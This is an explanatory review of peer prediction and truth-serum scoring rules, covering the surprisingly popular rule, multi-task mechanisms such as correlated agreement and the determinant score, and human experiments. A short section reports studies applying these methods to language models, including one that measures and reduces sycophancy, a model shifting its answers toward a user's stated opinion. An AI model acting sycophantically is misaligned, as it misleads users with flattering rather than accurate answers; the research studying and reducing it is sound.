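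If Ben saw "bad", he predicts a 38% chance that Cal will say "bad". The designer raises this forecast to 77% if Ann reports "bad" and lowers it to 0% if she reports "good". Given what Ben saw, the true chance is 58% if Ann also saw "bad", which is closer to 77%, and 26% if she saw "good", which is closer to 0%. The designer scores the adjusted forecast with the quadratic rule, under which a forecast closer to the true chance has a higher expected score, so Ann does best to be honest. Witkowski and Parkes prove that this also holds when Ben saw "good", and for almost any prior that the graders share, so Ann doesn't need to know what Ben saw. She also receives a separate score for her own prediction of Cal's report, and her total is never negative.

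### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

The same two questions, "What is your answer?" and "What will others say?", can also help estimate the truth. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses them in the surprisingly popular rule, which picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, probably because they know it is a large and historic city in the state. The capital is Harrisburg, and those who know this also tend to know that most people will get it wrong. People who vote "yes" predict that nearly everyone will agree with them, while people who vote "no" expect to be in the minority. The average predicted vote for "yes" is therefore higher than the actual vote, which makes "no" surprisingly popular.

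Prelec and colleagues explain the logic by comparing people's answers to tosses of a biased coin. Suppose that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it weren't. People know both percentages but not which situation they are in, so their predictions fall between 60% and 90%. Philadelphia is not the capital, so 60% vote yes. Because this is below the average prediction, the rule picks no. A majority vote would pick yes in both situations.

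Asking people how confident they are would not be enough. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions on which two thirds of people vote yes, the yes voters are 67% confident and the no voters are 83% confident. The correct answer is no to one question and yes to the other, so any rule based only on votes and confidence must get one of them wrong. However, people's predictions of how others will vote differ between the two questions. On average, they predict an 81% yes vote when the correct answer is no and a 42% yes vote when it is yes.

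In tests on 490 items, the surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48% fewer errors on questions about US state capitals, which resemble the Philadelphia example, but 14% fewer on general knowledge. On most of the general-knowledge questions, people predicted a vote between 40% and 60%, so the rule had little chance to overturn the majority.

The tests with art show how a majority can go wrong when everyone takes the same background knowledge into account. People estimated the prices of twentieth-century artworks, knowing that few sell for more than $30,000. The average art professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. Each voter had already allowed for the rarity of expensive art, so the vote counted the same fact many times. The surprisingly popular rule in effect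 required only about 25% of the votes, instead of 50%, to call a work expensive.

The rule can't supply knowledge that nobody in the crowd has. If the available evidence is misleading, the rule will choose the answer that best fits it. People can also manipulate the rule by predicting that few others will choose their preferred answer, which makes that answer more likely to win. Prelec and colleagues suggest using truth-serum payments to discourage this.

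### Extending the rule to rankings

Predicting the vote is much harder when the answer is a ranking. Four items can be ranked in 24 ways, and few people could estimate how many others will choose each ranking. In *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues (2026) instead asked people for their own ranking and the ranking they thought would be most common. They then applied the surprisingly popular rule to each pair of items.

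The study had 720 participants and 60 questions, each asking them to rank four countries by population, four films by box-office earnings or four paintings by auction price. Individual votes and predictions were, on average, about as accurate as random guesses. When people gave full rankings for both their votes and their predictions, combining the two recovered the true order better than six standard voting rules that used only the votes. It was also better at identifying the top item, except for paintings. Asking for more detailed predictions helped more than asking for more detailed votes.

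The method needed some reference answers. A predicted ranking shows which of two items most people will put first, but not what percentage will do so. Hosseini and colleagues converted the rankings into percentages using two numbers, which they chose by testing them on 15 questions with known answers.

These numbers can decide the result. In an example from Hosseini and colleagues, 40% of voters correctly rank *a* above *b*, and everyone predicts that most people will do the opposite. The method converts this prediction into a 35% share for *a* if the voter chose *a*, and a 40% share otherwise. The average predicted share is 38%, and the actual share is 40%, so *a* is surprisingly popular and the method chooses it. If the second conversion were 45%, the average would be 41% and the method would choose *b*.

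### Truth serums for language models

Liu, in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* (2026), a study for the machine-learning conference ICML, tested whether these methods improve the verdicts of AI graders by having four language models judge 871 code-review items. Every version of the truth serum that Liu tried, including the surprisingly popular rule, was less accurate than a majority vote. The gap was about one percentage point and statistically significant. A smaller test on 150 questions from three general benchmarks showed the same pattern.

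The truth serum did give better estimates of confidence. Every version reduced expected calibration error, the gap between how confident a system is and how often it is right, by 21% to 32% compared with the majority vote. Liu therefore recommends the truth serum for estimating confidence and a majority vote for choosing the answer.

Liu gives three reasons for the lower accuracy. The models learned from much of the same text, so their errors are not conditionally independent. They do not act strategically to earn a higher score. Their stated confidence is itself generated text, which may not come from consistent beliefs. Liu adds that the truth serum pulls extreme estimates towards the middle, which lowers accuracy somewhat but reduces overconfidence.

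The lack of strategy is the least convincing of these reasons. It matters when the aim is to reward honesty, but the surprisingly popular rule needs only honest votes and sensible predictions. The other two reasons could affect any of the methods. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, likewise warn that sampling more answers reinforces misconceptions that models share. If the models' own predictions are unreliable, that is a reason to replace them with predictions calculated from how often the models agree, as Ai and colleagues do.

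The size of the panel may also have contributed. Suppose four ideal graders from the running example judge an answer, and two say "good" and two say "bad". On average they predicted that 70% would say "good", but only half did, so the surprisingly popular rule picks "bad". Yet 90% of such answers are good. Over all answers, the rule would be right 83% of the time, and a majority vote with ties settled at random would be right 90% of the time. These graders meet every assumption of the rule except that the crowd is large.

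Mytsyk and colleagues had more success using the truth serum to train a single model. They wanted to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of language models to adapt their answers to what the user seems to believe. They gave SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, true-or-false questions together with a user's stated opinion. For each question, the model produced 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction of how people would answer. The truth serum scored the responses against one another, and training made the higher-scoring kinds of response more likely.

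Before training, the model changed its answer on 23% of the test questions when the user stated an opinion, compared with 4% afterwards. Its accuracy with the user's opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. The truth serum worked as well as a reward based on the correct answers. Training on the information score alone, without the prediction score, did not reduce sycophancy.

Mytsyk and colleagues also tried Witkowski and Parkes's robust version as the reward, and it did not reduce sycophancy. Another rule, the Peer Truth Serum, reduced it without requiring predictions. The two successful rules both give higher rewards for rarer answers, and Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that this is why they worked. They tested only four rules on one dataset, with a single training run for each set-up.

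Training of this kind can only bring out what the model already tends to believe. If most of the 64 responses reflect the same misconception, the truth serum gives the model no incentive to abandon it. The training can also get stuck. In two of the runs, the model came to give the same answer every time. All 64 responses to a question then received the same score, so the reward could not move the model away from that answer.

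## How can scores across many questions stop empty agreement from paying?

When two graders both report "good" on a single question, the designer cannot tell whether they read the answer or say "good" every time. Their reports on other questions help distinguish these cases. Graders who always say "good" agree as often when judging different answers as when judging the same one, whereas graders who read the answers agree more often when judging the same one.

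Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, based a payment rule on this difference. They were thinking of crowd workers and students in large online courses, who form a judgement only because someone asks for it. In their model, a grader who makes no effort is right half the time, the same as guessing.

### Subtracting the agreement that would happen anyway

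Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, state the rule in a form that needs only two graders and three questions. The graders report on a batch of questions, and the designer then scores them:

1. Pick a question that both graders answered, and give each grader a point if their reports match.
2. Pick two other questions, one answered by the first grader and one by the second.
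3. Take a point from each grader if the first grader's report on one of these matches the second grader's report on the other.

The graders must not know which questions the designer will use in which step.

In the running example, two honest graders match on the same answer 68% of the time. On different answers, they both say "good" with probability 0.74 × 0.74 and both say "bad" with probability 0.26 × 0.26, so they match 61.5% of the time. Their average score is therefore 0.68 − 0.615 = 0.065. Two graders who always say "good" gain a point and lose a point every time, so they score zero. If only one of them always says "good" and the other is honest, they match 74% of the time in both comparisons, so their average score is also zero.

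Zhang and colleagues describe a version that makes the incentive behind a single report easier to see. It compares the grader's report on the shared question with the peer's report on a different question. A grader who has seen "bad" expects the peer to report "bad" 38.5% of the time on the same answer and 26% of the time on another answer. Reporting "bad" therefore earns the difference, 0.125 on average. Reporting "good" loses 0.125, because the peer reports "good" 61.5% of the time on the same answer and 74% on another. A grader who has seen "good" gains 0.044 by reporting "good" and loses 0.044 by reporting "bad".

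If a share *p* of the answers are good and both graders have accuracy *q*, an honest pair averages a score of 2*p*(1 − *p*)(2*q* − 1)². This is positive for any accuracy above one half, so graders don't need to be right more often than the AI system, as they would under output agreement. The reward still shrinks as the system improves. If 99% of the answers were good, honest graders would average 0.007, about a ninth of their average in the running example. In that example, a point must be worth at least $1.54 to cover the same 10 cents' worth of effort per answer as before.

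Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium for questions with two possible answers, and that no other equilibrium pays more. This holds even if graders differ in ability and change strategy from one question to the next. However, two graders who both reverse every report also average 0.065. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that honest effort becomes essentially the only equilibrium if every question has some chance, however small, of going to a trusted grader who is honest and more accurate than a coin toss. The designer doesn't need to know who the trusted graders are.

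### More than two possible answers

With more categories, rewarding only exact matches can encourage graders to blur distinctions. The Delta matrix shows why. For each pair of signals, it gives the probability that two graders have those signals on the same question minus the probability that they have them on different questions. In the running example, both graders see "good" with probability 0.58 on the same answer and 0.74 × 0.74 = 0.5476 on different answers, so the entry for that pair is 0.0324. The other entries are calculated the same way.

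| | Second grader sees "good" | Second grader sees "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| **First grader sees "good"** | +0.0324 | −0.0324 |
| **First grader sees "bad"** | −0.0324 | +0.0324 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays honest graders the sum of the diagonal, which is 0.065. They can't do better, because the diagonal contains every positive entry.

Now suppose that graders rate essays as "poor", "fair" or "good", and that these ratings make up 40%, 20% and 40% of their reports. A grader who thinks an essay is poor may well have a peer who thinks it is fair, so the Delta matrix could look like this:

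| | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poor** | +0.09 | +0.02 | −0.11 |
| **Fair** | +0.02 | +0.02 | −0.04 |
| **Good** | −0.11 | −0.04 | +0.15 |

Honest graders score an average of 0.09 + 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.26. If both say "poor" whenever they think "fair", their average also includes the two entries where one saw "poor" and the other "fair", and it rises to 0.30. The designer can then no longer tell poor essays from fair ones.

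Shnayder and colleagues found that this problem is common when they examined 325,523 peer assessments of 104 questions from 17 online courses. Exact matching was safe on about a third of the questions with three possible marks, and on none of those with four or five. Neighbouring marks tended to go together. If one student gave a 2, another was more likely to give a 3.

Their solution, the correlated agreement mechanism, counts two reports as a match whenever the pair's entry in the Delta matrix is positive. In the essay example, "poor" and "fair" now match, so honest graders earn 0.30 while still reporting them as separate grades. Two honest graders collect every positive entry and no negative ones, so no other pair of strategies can earn more.

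This makes the mechanism informed truthful, meaning that honest reporting by both graders is an equilibrium, no pair of strategies has a higher expected score, and any pair in which either grader ignores the answers has a strictly lower one. Some kinds of misreporting can still tie with honesty. In the essay example, graders who call every fair essay "poor" also score 0.30, because the mechanism treats those two ratings identically. Such ties were possible on roughly half of the 104 course questions.

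The designer needs to know which entries are positive, but not how large they are. If the designer doesn't know the signs, Shnayder and colleagues suggest splitting the questions in half, estimating the signs from the reports on each half, and using them to score the other half. Graders would gain nothing by distorting the estimates, because even if they could choose which reports counted as matches, they would do best by choosing the true signs and reporting honestly. Because the signs are estimates, this version guarantees only that honesty is close to the best strategy, with a gap that shrinks as the number of questions grows.

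Reversing or relabelling the categories remains a problem for the whole approach. In *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*, Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021) study when a designer can make honesty strictly better than every alternative. They show that what can be elicited depends on what the designer already knows. If someone erased the names of one grader's categories and left only the pattern of reports, the designer would have to know enough to restore the names. In the running example, knowing that most answers are good would be enough.

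### Why paying for mutual information works

Subtracting chance agreement is one way to measure how strongly two graders' reports depend on each other. Kong and Schoenebeck proposed using this dependence as the payment, measured by mutual information or something similar. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, require such a measure to be zero when the reports are independent, so that empty agreement earns nothing. They also require that neither grader be able to raise it by garbling their reports.

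Garbling a report means changing or randomising it without learning anything more about the question. A grader knows about the peer's report only through their own signal, so garbling can lose information about the peer but cannot add any. This is the data processing inequality.

Suppose a grader in the running example reports "good" for half of the answers they saw as "bad". The mutual information between their reports and an honest peer's then falls from 0.019 bits to 0.008. A grader paid in proportion to mutual information therefore does best by reporting exactly what they saw, although consistently swapping the labels pays equally well because it preserves all the information.

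The designer, however, sees only a limited number of reports and must estimate the mutual information from them. No scoring formula for a fixed number of questions has an average exactly equal to ordinary mutual information. The probability of a set of reports on *k* questions is a product of *k* probabilities, and the average score is a sum of these products, each multiplied by the fixed score for that set. The average is therefore a polynomial in the probabilities, while mutual information contains logarithms and isn't a polynomial. With an approximate estimate, honesty would be only approximately optimal.

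### The determinant score

*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) introduces determinant mutual information, a measure that avoids this difficulty. It is the absolute value of the determinant of the table of joint probabilities. For two categories, the determinant is the product of the two matching entries minus the product of the two mismatching ones. In the running example it is 0.58 × 0.10 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.0324.

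The determinant is zero when the reports are independent. Garbling multiplies it by the determinant of the grader's strategy, which is the table of probabilities for each report given each signal. The strategy's determinant lies between −1 and 1, and it equals −1 or 1 only if the grader is honest or relabels the categories. For the grader who hides half of the "bad" signals, it is one half, so the determinant for the reports falls from 0.0324 to 0.0162.

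To turn this measure into a payment, Kong's mechanism takes these steps:

1. Divide the questions into two groups, each with at least as many questions as there are categories.
2. For each group, make a table that counts how often the two graders gave each combination of reports.
3. Multiply the determinants of the two tables. With several peers, add up the results.

Because the two groups are independent, the average payment is proportional to the square of the true determinant. Squaring removes the sign, so the mechanism also works for two people with opposite tastes, whose honest reports usually disagree. The designer doesn't need to know how the reports are related.

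The mechanism needs at least twice as many questions as categories because a group with fewer questions than categories always has a determinant of zero. For example, one question fills only one cell of a two-by-two table. Yes-or-no judgements therefore need at least four questions, and ratings from one to five need at least ten.

Kong calls the mechanism dominantly truthful, meaning that honesty maximises a grader's expected payment whatever strategies the peers use, provided that everyone treats all questions the same way. Honesty also pays strictly more than any strategy except relabelling if at least one peer with related information is honest. But reading the answers may still not be worth the effort, because if every peer always says "good", a grader earns zero whatever they report.

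The score can also rank graders. When each grader is as accurate on good answers as on bad ones, and graders' errors are conditionally independent, the determinant for two graders is *p*(1 − *p*) times the product of their edges (an edge is twice a grader's accuracy minus one). Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal grade the same answers. Ann and Ben receive the same score for their comparison with each other, so their payments differ only because of their comparisons with Cal. The more accurate of the two has the higher expected payment. Kong proves a general version for three or more informative graders, measuring each grader's quality by the determinant of their reports against the truth.

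### How many questions are enough?

*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) shows that no other scheme with a fixed number of questions works with fewer. The argument is simplest for two categories. The average payment is a polynomial that must be zero whenever the reports are independent, so it must contain the determinant as a factor. The average payment also can't be negative, because a grader could then raise it to zero by reporting at random. The determinant can have either sign, so it must appear squared. Each term of its square is a product of four probabilities, and estimating such a product takes four questions.

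Aznag and colleagues prove that with four or five yes-or-no questions, the squared determinant and its constant multiples are the only measures that work. With six questions, other measures also work. They also found the method of scoring four questions whose scores vary least. The following table shows this method applied to two honest graders from the running example.

| Reports on the four questions | Score | How often |
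|---|---|---|
| Both say "good" on two and "bad" on two | +2.67 | 2.0% |
| They disagree on all four, twice in each direction | +2.67 | 0.4% |
| Each of the four combinations occurs once | −1.33 | 3.6% |
| Anything else | 0 | 94.0% |

The average is 0.017, which is 16 times the squared determinant, as intended. Yet these honest graders usually receive nothing, and they lose points more often than they gain them. Four questions are enough to make honesty the best strategy on average, but we can learn very little about any particular grader from them.

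Scoring many questions together reduces the noise. By a rough calculation, honest graders in the example need about 700 questions before their average determinant score is two standard deviations above zero. With Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, averaged over every possible pair of questions, they need about 170. The determinant score requires more questions because it squares an estimate, which doubles the relative error. Squaring also makes it unnecessary to know whether the graders tend to agree or disagree.

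With three or more categories, the determinant can also be zero when the reports are clearly related, because it is zero whenever one row of the probability table is a mixture of the others. Kong also proves a restriction for graders who use scales of different sizes. If one rates out of five stars and the other says only "yes" or "no", no scheme that meets these requirements with a fixed number of questions can give the first grader any reward on average.

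Aznag and colleagues avoid this restriction by letting the number of questions vary. In one scheme, the designer keeps asking questions until the grader repeats their first report. The grader gains a point if the peer gave the same report on both the first and last questions, and loses a point if the peer gave the same report on both the first and second. With two categories, this takes three questions on average. A faster variant gives a larger reward the longer the questioning lasts, so a grader can exploit it by refusing to repeat the first report.

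### Correcting for a peer's mistakes

Surrogate scoring rules, which Yang Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, use the peer's report in place of the reference answer and correct for how often the peer is wrong. Suppose a correct verdict should earn one point and a wrong verdict nothing, and that the peer is right 80% of the time on both good and bad answers. The designer can give 1.33 points for matching the peer and subtract 0.33 for a mismatch. A grader with the correct verdict then averages 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1 point, and one with the wrong verdict averages 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0.

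The average score equals the score a grader would have received against a reference answer, so giving one point per correct verdict still favours always saying "good" in the running example. If graders report probabilities instead, the designer can imitate a proper scoring rule and reward honest forecasts. The designer must also know the peer's error rates or estimate them from many questions, so Zheng and colleagues describe the scheme's guarantee as approximate.

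### When questions or strategies differ

All the schemes that subtract chance agreement or measure dependence assume that the questions look alike before anyone reads the answers. If some topics have mostly good answers and others mostly bad ones, two graders who base their grades only on the topic will agree more often on the same question than on different ones, and the designer will reward them for it.

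Most of the guarantees also assume that graders use the same strategy on every question. Shnayder and colleagues show that correlated agreement doesn't need this assumption if each grader sees the questions in a separate random order. A grader who changes strategy from question to question then gets the same average score as one who uses a single mixed strategy throughout. Their argument doesn't cover the determinant score, which multiplies results from different questions.

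People who see a whole batch may well let their report on one item depend on the others. For example, a student might avoid failing every classmate, or a referee might avoid rejecting every paper. Frongillo (2026) proves in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* that honesty is still a best response under the determinant score, even when such strategies are allowed, as long as the peers treat all questions alike. It is therefore still an equilibrium for everyone to report honestly.

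The stronger guarantees fail, as Frongillo's example shows. Two graders always see the same thing on each of four questions, and "high" and "low" are equally likely. They earn an average of 1/4 by reporting honestly, but 1 every time if both report "high, low, high, low" without looking. If one grader follows this pattern, the other earns 0 on average by being honest and 1 by copying it. Giving each grader the questions in a separate random order would disrupt this particular pattern, but it doesn't help if the graders can see the whole batch and recognise the questions.

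### When graders see more than they can report

A grader who must choose between "good" and "bad" usually has a more detailed impression of the answer. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) shows that this extra detail can undermine the designer's choice of standard. In the paper's main example, an answer's quality follows a standard normal distribution, and each grader sees the quality plus an independent standard normal error.

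Suppose a teacher asks graders to say "good" only if their impression is above 1, which is a fairly high bar. Across all answers, a peer who follows the instruction says "good" 24% of the time. A grader whose impression of an answer is just below 1 expects the peer to say "good" about it 34% of the time. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, this grader gains 0.10 on average by reporting "good", against the instruction, and loses 0.10 by reporting "bad". If everyone with a borderline impression does the same, the bar falls, and graders just below the new bar have the same incentive. The bar keeps falling until it settles at zero, the average quality.

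Output agreement does worse in this example, because any bar other than zero drifts further from zero until everyone gives the same report. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule keeps the reports informative, but the graders' information determines the standard, and the teacher's instruction has no lasting effect. Frongillo and colleagues find similar limits for the determinant score and the robust Bayesian truth serum. They suggest asking for a finer rating, such as "low", "medium" or "high", scoring it by correlated agreement, and then converting it to a pass or fail. In the normal example, this lets the designer choose among more standards that graders will stick to.

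### Bonuses and letter grades

The guarantees so far concern average scores, but students may care only about passing, and crowd workers often receive a bonus only if their score is high enough. Zhang and colleagues show that honesty can then fail to be the best strategy. In the running example, suppose two graders judge the same two answers, and the designer uses each answer once for the reward and once for the deduction. An honest grader with an honest peer has an 11.6% chance of scoring 1, a 5.1% chance of scoring −1, and otherwise scores 0. A grader who always says "good" scores 0 every time. If a negative score means failing the course, always saying "good" is safer, even though honesty has the higher average score.

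Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a stricter requirement, stochastic dominance. For every possible score, an honest grader must be at least as likely to get that score or higher as a grader using any other strategy. Honesty is then the best strategy for anyone who prefers higher scores, however the designer converts scores into grades or bonuses.

One way to do this is to turn the score into a lottery with a single prize. In the two-answer example, scores of −1, 0 and 1 could become chances of 0%, 50% and 100%. An honest participant then wins the prize 53.2% of the time, and one who always says "good" wins it 50% of the time. The lottery adds a lot of noise. Splitting a long list of questions into separate groups, running a lottery for each and averaging the results removes some of the noise.

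For two categories, Zhang and colleagues also designed a less noisy scheme called enforced agreement. The designer decides in advance how many reports of each kind to count. If the target is 74 "good" reports out of 100 and a grader gives 80, the designer changes six randomly chosen "good" reports to "bad". The grader then earns a point for each match with the peer. A grader who says "good" every time has 26 reports changed at random and matches an honest peer only 61.5% of the time, so overusing the common report does not help. Honesty satisfies the stricter requirement for any target, as long as a peer is more likely to have seen "good" when the grader did, and likewise for "bad".

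Zhang and colleagues simulated 50 workers labelling chemical compounds, using real labels to estimate how often workers agree. Enforced agreement with a bonus for high scores needed a smaller budget than any other scheme they tested to produce a given level of effort. With more than two categories, enforced agreement can still make honest answers score highest on average if the designer knows how the graders' signals are related, but it no longer meets the stricter requirement.

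## Do people report honestly when peers decide their score?

Zhang and colleagues simulated their workers. Real participants have been much less predictable, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether these payment rules make people more honest.

### Trick or treat

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues had 1,988 paid online workers play 861 games based on a Halloween story. A group of children visits a house that gives out M&M's and gummy bears. The house is equally likely to be one of two types, one where 20% of the sweets are M&M's and one where 70% are. Each child privately receives one sweet and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown can't check, so he pays each child based on what that child and the others claim.

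The workers played in fixed groups of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of the others' past claims. Each received $1 for taking part and a bonus equal to their average payment per round. The first version of the game compared each player with one randomly chosen peer.

| | Peer claims M&M's | Peer claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| **Player claims M&M's** | $1.50 | $0.10 |
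| **Player claims gummy bears** | $0.30 | $1.20 |

If the other players are honest, a player with a gummy bear expects about $0.90 for reporting it and $0.57 for claiming M&M's. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and it pays $0.91 on average. But if everyone always claims M&M's, everyone gets $1.50. The share of groups that always claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46% during the game, while only 5% of groups ended up honest.

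Gao and colleagues then tried to make the uninformative equilibria less attractive. When they paid $1.50 for matching claims of either sweet, 36% of the groups settled on claiming gummy bears, which are slightly more common. They also tested two rules for groups of four. Under one, unanimous claims were no longer an equilibrium. Under the other, unanimous claims earned only $0.15, compared with $0.50 for honesty. Hardly any groups settled on unanimous claims, but none settled on honesty either.

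Another 411 workers played alone for a flat $0.90 per round. Two thirds of them were honest in every round, compared with 15% to 20% of the players in the first version and the two four-player versions.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to peer prediction. Players only had to repeat what they had seen, so honesty took no effort and there was no laziness for the payments to overcome. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may do better when honest reporting is much more work than strategic reporting. The workers on flat pay also saw nobody else's claims, while the others had many rounds to learn to coordinate with the same partners. The experiment also tested payments for single questions. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, a group that always claimed M&M's would have earned nothing.

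### Claiming to know things that don't exist

The truth serum has a better record, at least in the experiments reported in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013). Participants saw lists of names, films, brands and scientific terms and said which ones they recognised. A third of the items were made up, such as the film *School for Dogs*, so anyone who claimed to know them was exaggerating, careless or mistaken.

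The first experiment had 133 participants in university laboratories. In the truth-serum groups, the top third by information score won $25 each. In the comparison groups, a random third won $25 each, and the researchers asked everyone to be honest. The second experiment had 117 students, who took part online. The truth-serum groups earned $1.50 per point of information score and saw the payment after each item, while the comparison groups earned a flat 25 cents per item. In both experiments, some groups also received a bonus for every item they claimed to recognise.

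| Invented items that participants claimed to recognise | Without truth serum | With truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no bonus for claims | 20% | 14% |
| First experiment, 10 cents per claim | 42% | 14% |
| Second experiment, no bonus for claims | 24% | 13% |
| Second experiment, 25 cents per claim | 55% | 16% |

Without the bonus for claims, recognition of real items fell only slightly, from 58% to 57% in the first experiment and from 58% to 54% in the second. The truth serum therefore did more than make people reluctant to say yes.

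In another experiment, 70 people received 15 cents for each item they claimed to know. Those who had signed an oath to tell the truth claimed to know 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% for those under the truth serum. Weaver and Prelec also asked 114 people to vote on whether everyone in the study should donate $4 to an arts agency. In a hypothetical vote, 76% were in favour, but 44% were when real money was at stake. When the hypothetical vote came with truth-serum payments, 47% were in favour, close to the result with real money.

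Gao and colleagues cite a 2012 survey that used the truth serum to study a more sensitive subject, questionable research practices in psychology. Its researchers emailed 5,964 academic psychologists in the United States, and 2,155 responded. The survey was anonymous, so the scores determined the size of a donation to charity. In the comparison group, the donation did not depend on the answers.

Excluding data falsification, the average admission rate across nine practices was 36.6% with the truth serum and 33.0% without it. Only two of the ten differences were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. With the serum, the share who admitted stopping data collection early because they had the result they wanted rose from 15.6% to 22.5%, and the share who admitted presenting an unexpected finding as a prediction rose from 27% to 35%. The share who admitted falsifying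 data rose from 0.6% to 1.7%, but so few people admitted it that the difference could be chance. The true rates are unknown, but few psychologists have a reason to confess to something they didn't do.

These experiments were small for a method whose proof assumes a large crowd. *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) tested the method on larger groups, with tasks such as reporting coin flips and dice rolls. The researchers couldn't see any individual's result, but they knew what distribution honest reports should follow overall. The truth serum brought the reports closer to that distribution.

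### The payment or the promise?

In most truth-serum experiments, participants read that an MIT professor had invented a scoring method that rewards honesty, and that the journal *Science* had published it. Reading this may make people more honest even if the payments don't affect them.

Weaver and Prelec therefore ran the recognition test with 27 people who were told nothing about honesty or how the payments worked, and who only saw what they had earned after each item. Overall, these participants claimed to know 19% of the invented items, compared with 24% for flat pay and 13% for the full truth serum in the second experiment. They claimed fewer as the test went on, and in the last quarter of the list they claimed fewer than either of those groups, although only the difference from flat pay was statistically significant.

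This is good evidence that people can learn from the payments alone. However, the researchers had fixed the payments in advance, using scores from the second experiment's truth-serum group. Those scores came from mostly honest answers, and the 27 participants couldn't have changed the payments by all exaggerating together. In the first experiment, the group that received 10 cents per claim without the truth serum exaggerated so much that claiming to know an invented item would have had a higher information score than denying it. The promise may therefore matter in the full method, since people have a financial reason to be honest only if they expect others to be honest.

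Two later studies were registered reports, meaning reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected any data. In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen asked 706 people in Britain for their opinions on seven philosophical questions, such as determinism and the morality of torture. An earlier study by Schoenegger had found that the truth serum changed the answers to four of them. This time, answers under the truth serum did not differ significantly from those under flat pay on any of the seven.

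One comparison group received bonuses under the same rule as the truth-serum group, but its instructions mentioned "quality" instead of truth. It also made its predictions after answering all the questions, instead of alongside each one. Its answers differed from the truth-serum group's on two of the seven questions, although two other statistical tests found no difference. The wording may therefore matter a little. People have little reason to lie about determinism, so the study was a better test of whether the truth serum makes people answer more carefully than of whether it stops them lying.

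In *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) chose questions that people might well lie about. They asked 877 people from six English-speaking countries how far they agreed with ten statements, such as that some groups of people are simply inferior to others. Everyone received £1, and in the truth-serum groups the top half could earn up to £1 more. Neville and Williams expected the truth serum to increase agreement, but it reduced it, with averages of about 23 with the truth serum and 25 without it on a scale from 10 to 50. Paying half of the bonus midway, to show that the researchers kept their promises, made no difference.

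Perhaps people who knew that researchers were scoring their truthfulness tried harder to look good, or thought more carefully and found that they disagreed with the statements. Neville and Williams acknowledge that they may also have misjudged which answers are socially desirable. For example, many people in a young sample may not be embarrassed to say that younger workers are more productive.

The successes are mostly in studies where the researchers could check the answers against something, such as invented items, coin flips or a real vote. Neither registered report had such a check. The two reports give good reason to doubt that the truth serum reliably changes survey answers, but they can't show whether the answers became less honest.

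### Do better graders get higher scores?

Burrell and Schoenebeck describe an experiment with a task that takes effort, grading classmates' work. Students on an artificial intelligence course at the Swiss university EPFL graded quizzes for extra credit. Those who earned it under a version of the Peer Truth Serum graded more accurately than students under simpler reward schemes.

A scoring rule can encourage good grading without always giving the best graders the highest scores. Suppose that half of the submissions are good, and that Ann judges 90% of them correctly and Ben 70%. Each grades 40 submissions alongside a different peer who is right 80% of the time. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, Ann averages 0.24 points per submission and Ben averages 0.12, so both have a reason to be honest. But scores also depend on luck, so Ben would score higher than Ann about one time in eight, by a rough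 calculation.

Burrell and Schoenebeck say a rule has *measurement integrity* if its rewards can be used to measure how good each grader's reports are. They tested a range of peer prediction rules for this property, using a simulated class and real grades from four semesters. They also measured how much students could gain by reporting strategically.

Most of the rules measured quality poorly compared with simple baselines, and those that measured it best were highly vulnerable to strategic reporting. Combining some of the rules with a statistical model of how students grade gave the best balance between measuring quality and resisting strategic reporting. Such a model can, for example, treat each mark as the true quality plus the grader's usual bias and some random error. The model helps when data are scarce, but only if it describes the students reasonably well.

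Classrooms normally produce little data. According to Burrell and Schoenebeck, students typically complete about ten assignments and grade three to six submissions for each, or 30 to 60 grades per student. In the running example, honest graders needed about 170 questions before their average score under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule was clearly above zero. Shnayder and Parkes, in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, also link score variability to fairness. They simulated several rules on three million peer assessments from the online teaching platform edX.

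Longer tests make it easier to rank participants. In Weaver and Prelec's second experiment, which had 60 items, people's total information scores correlated at 0.69 with how well they distinguished real items from invented ones. Three participants scored much lower than everyone else. One of them claimed to know *The Deli*, a film that never reached American cinemas, but not the cult comedy *The Big Lebowski*.

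### Forecasts that nobody can check

Forecasters usually receive a score once the outcome is known. This is impossible for questions about the next century or about what would have happened under a different policy. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two separate teams and rewarding each person for being close to the other team's median forecast. The prize is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between the two forecasts.

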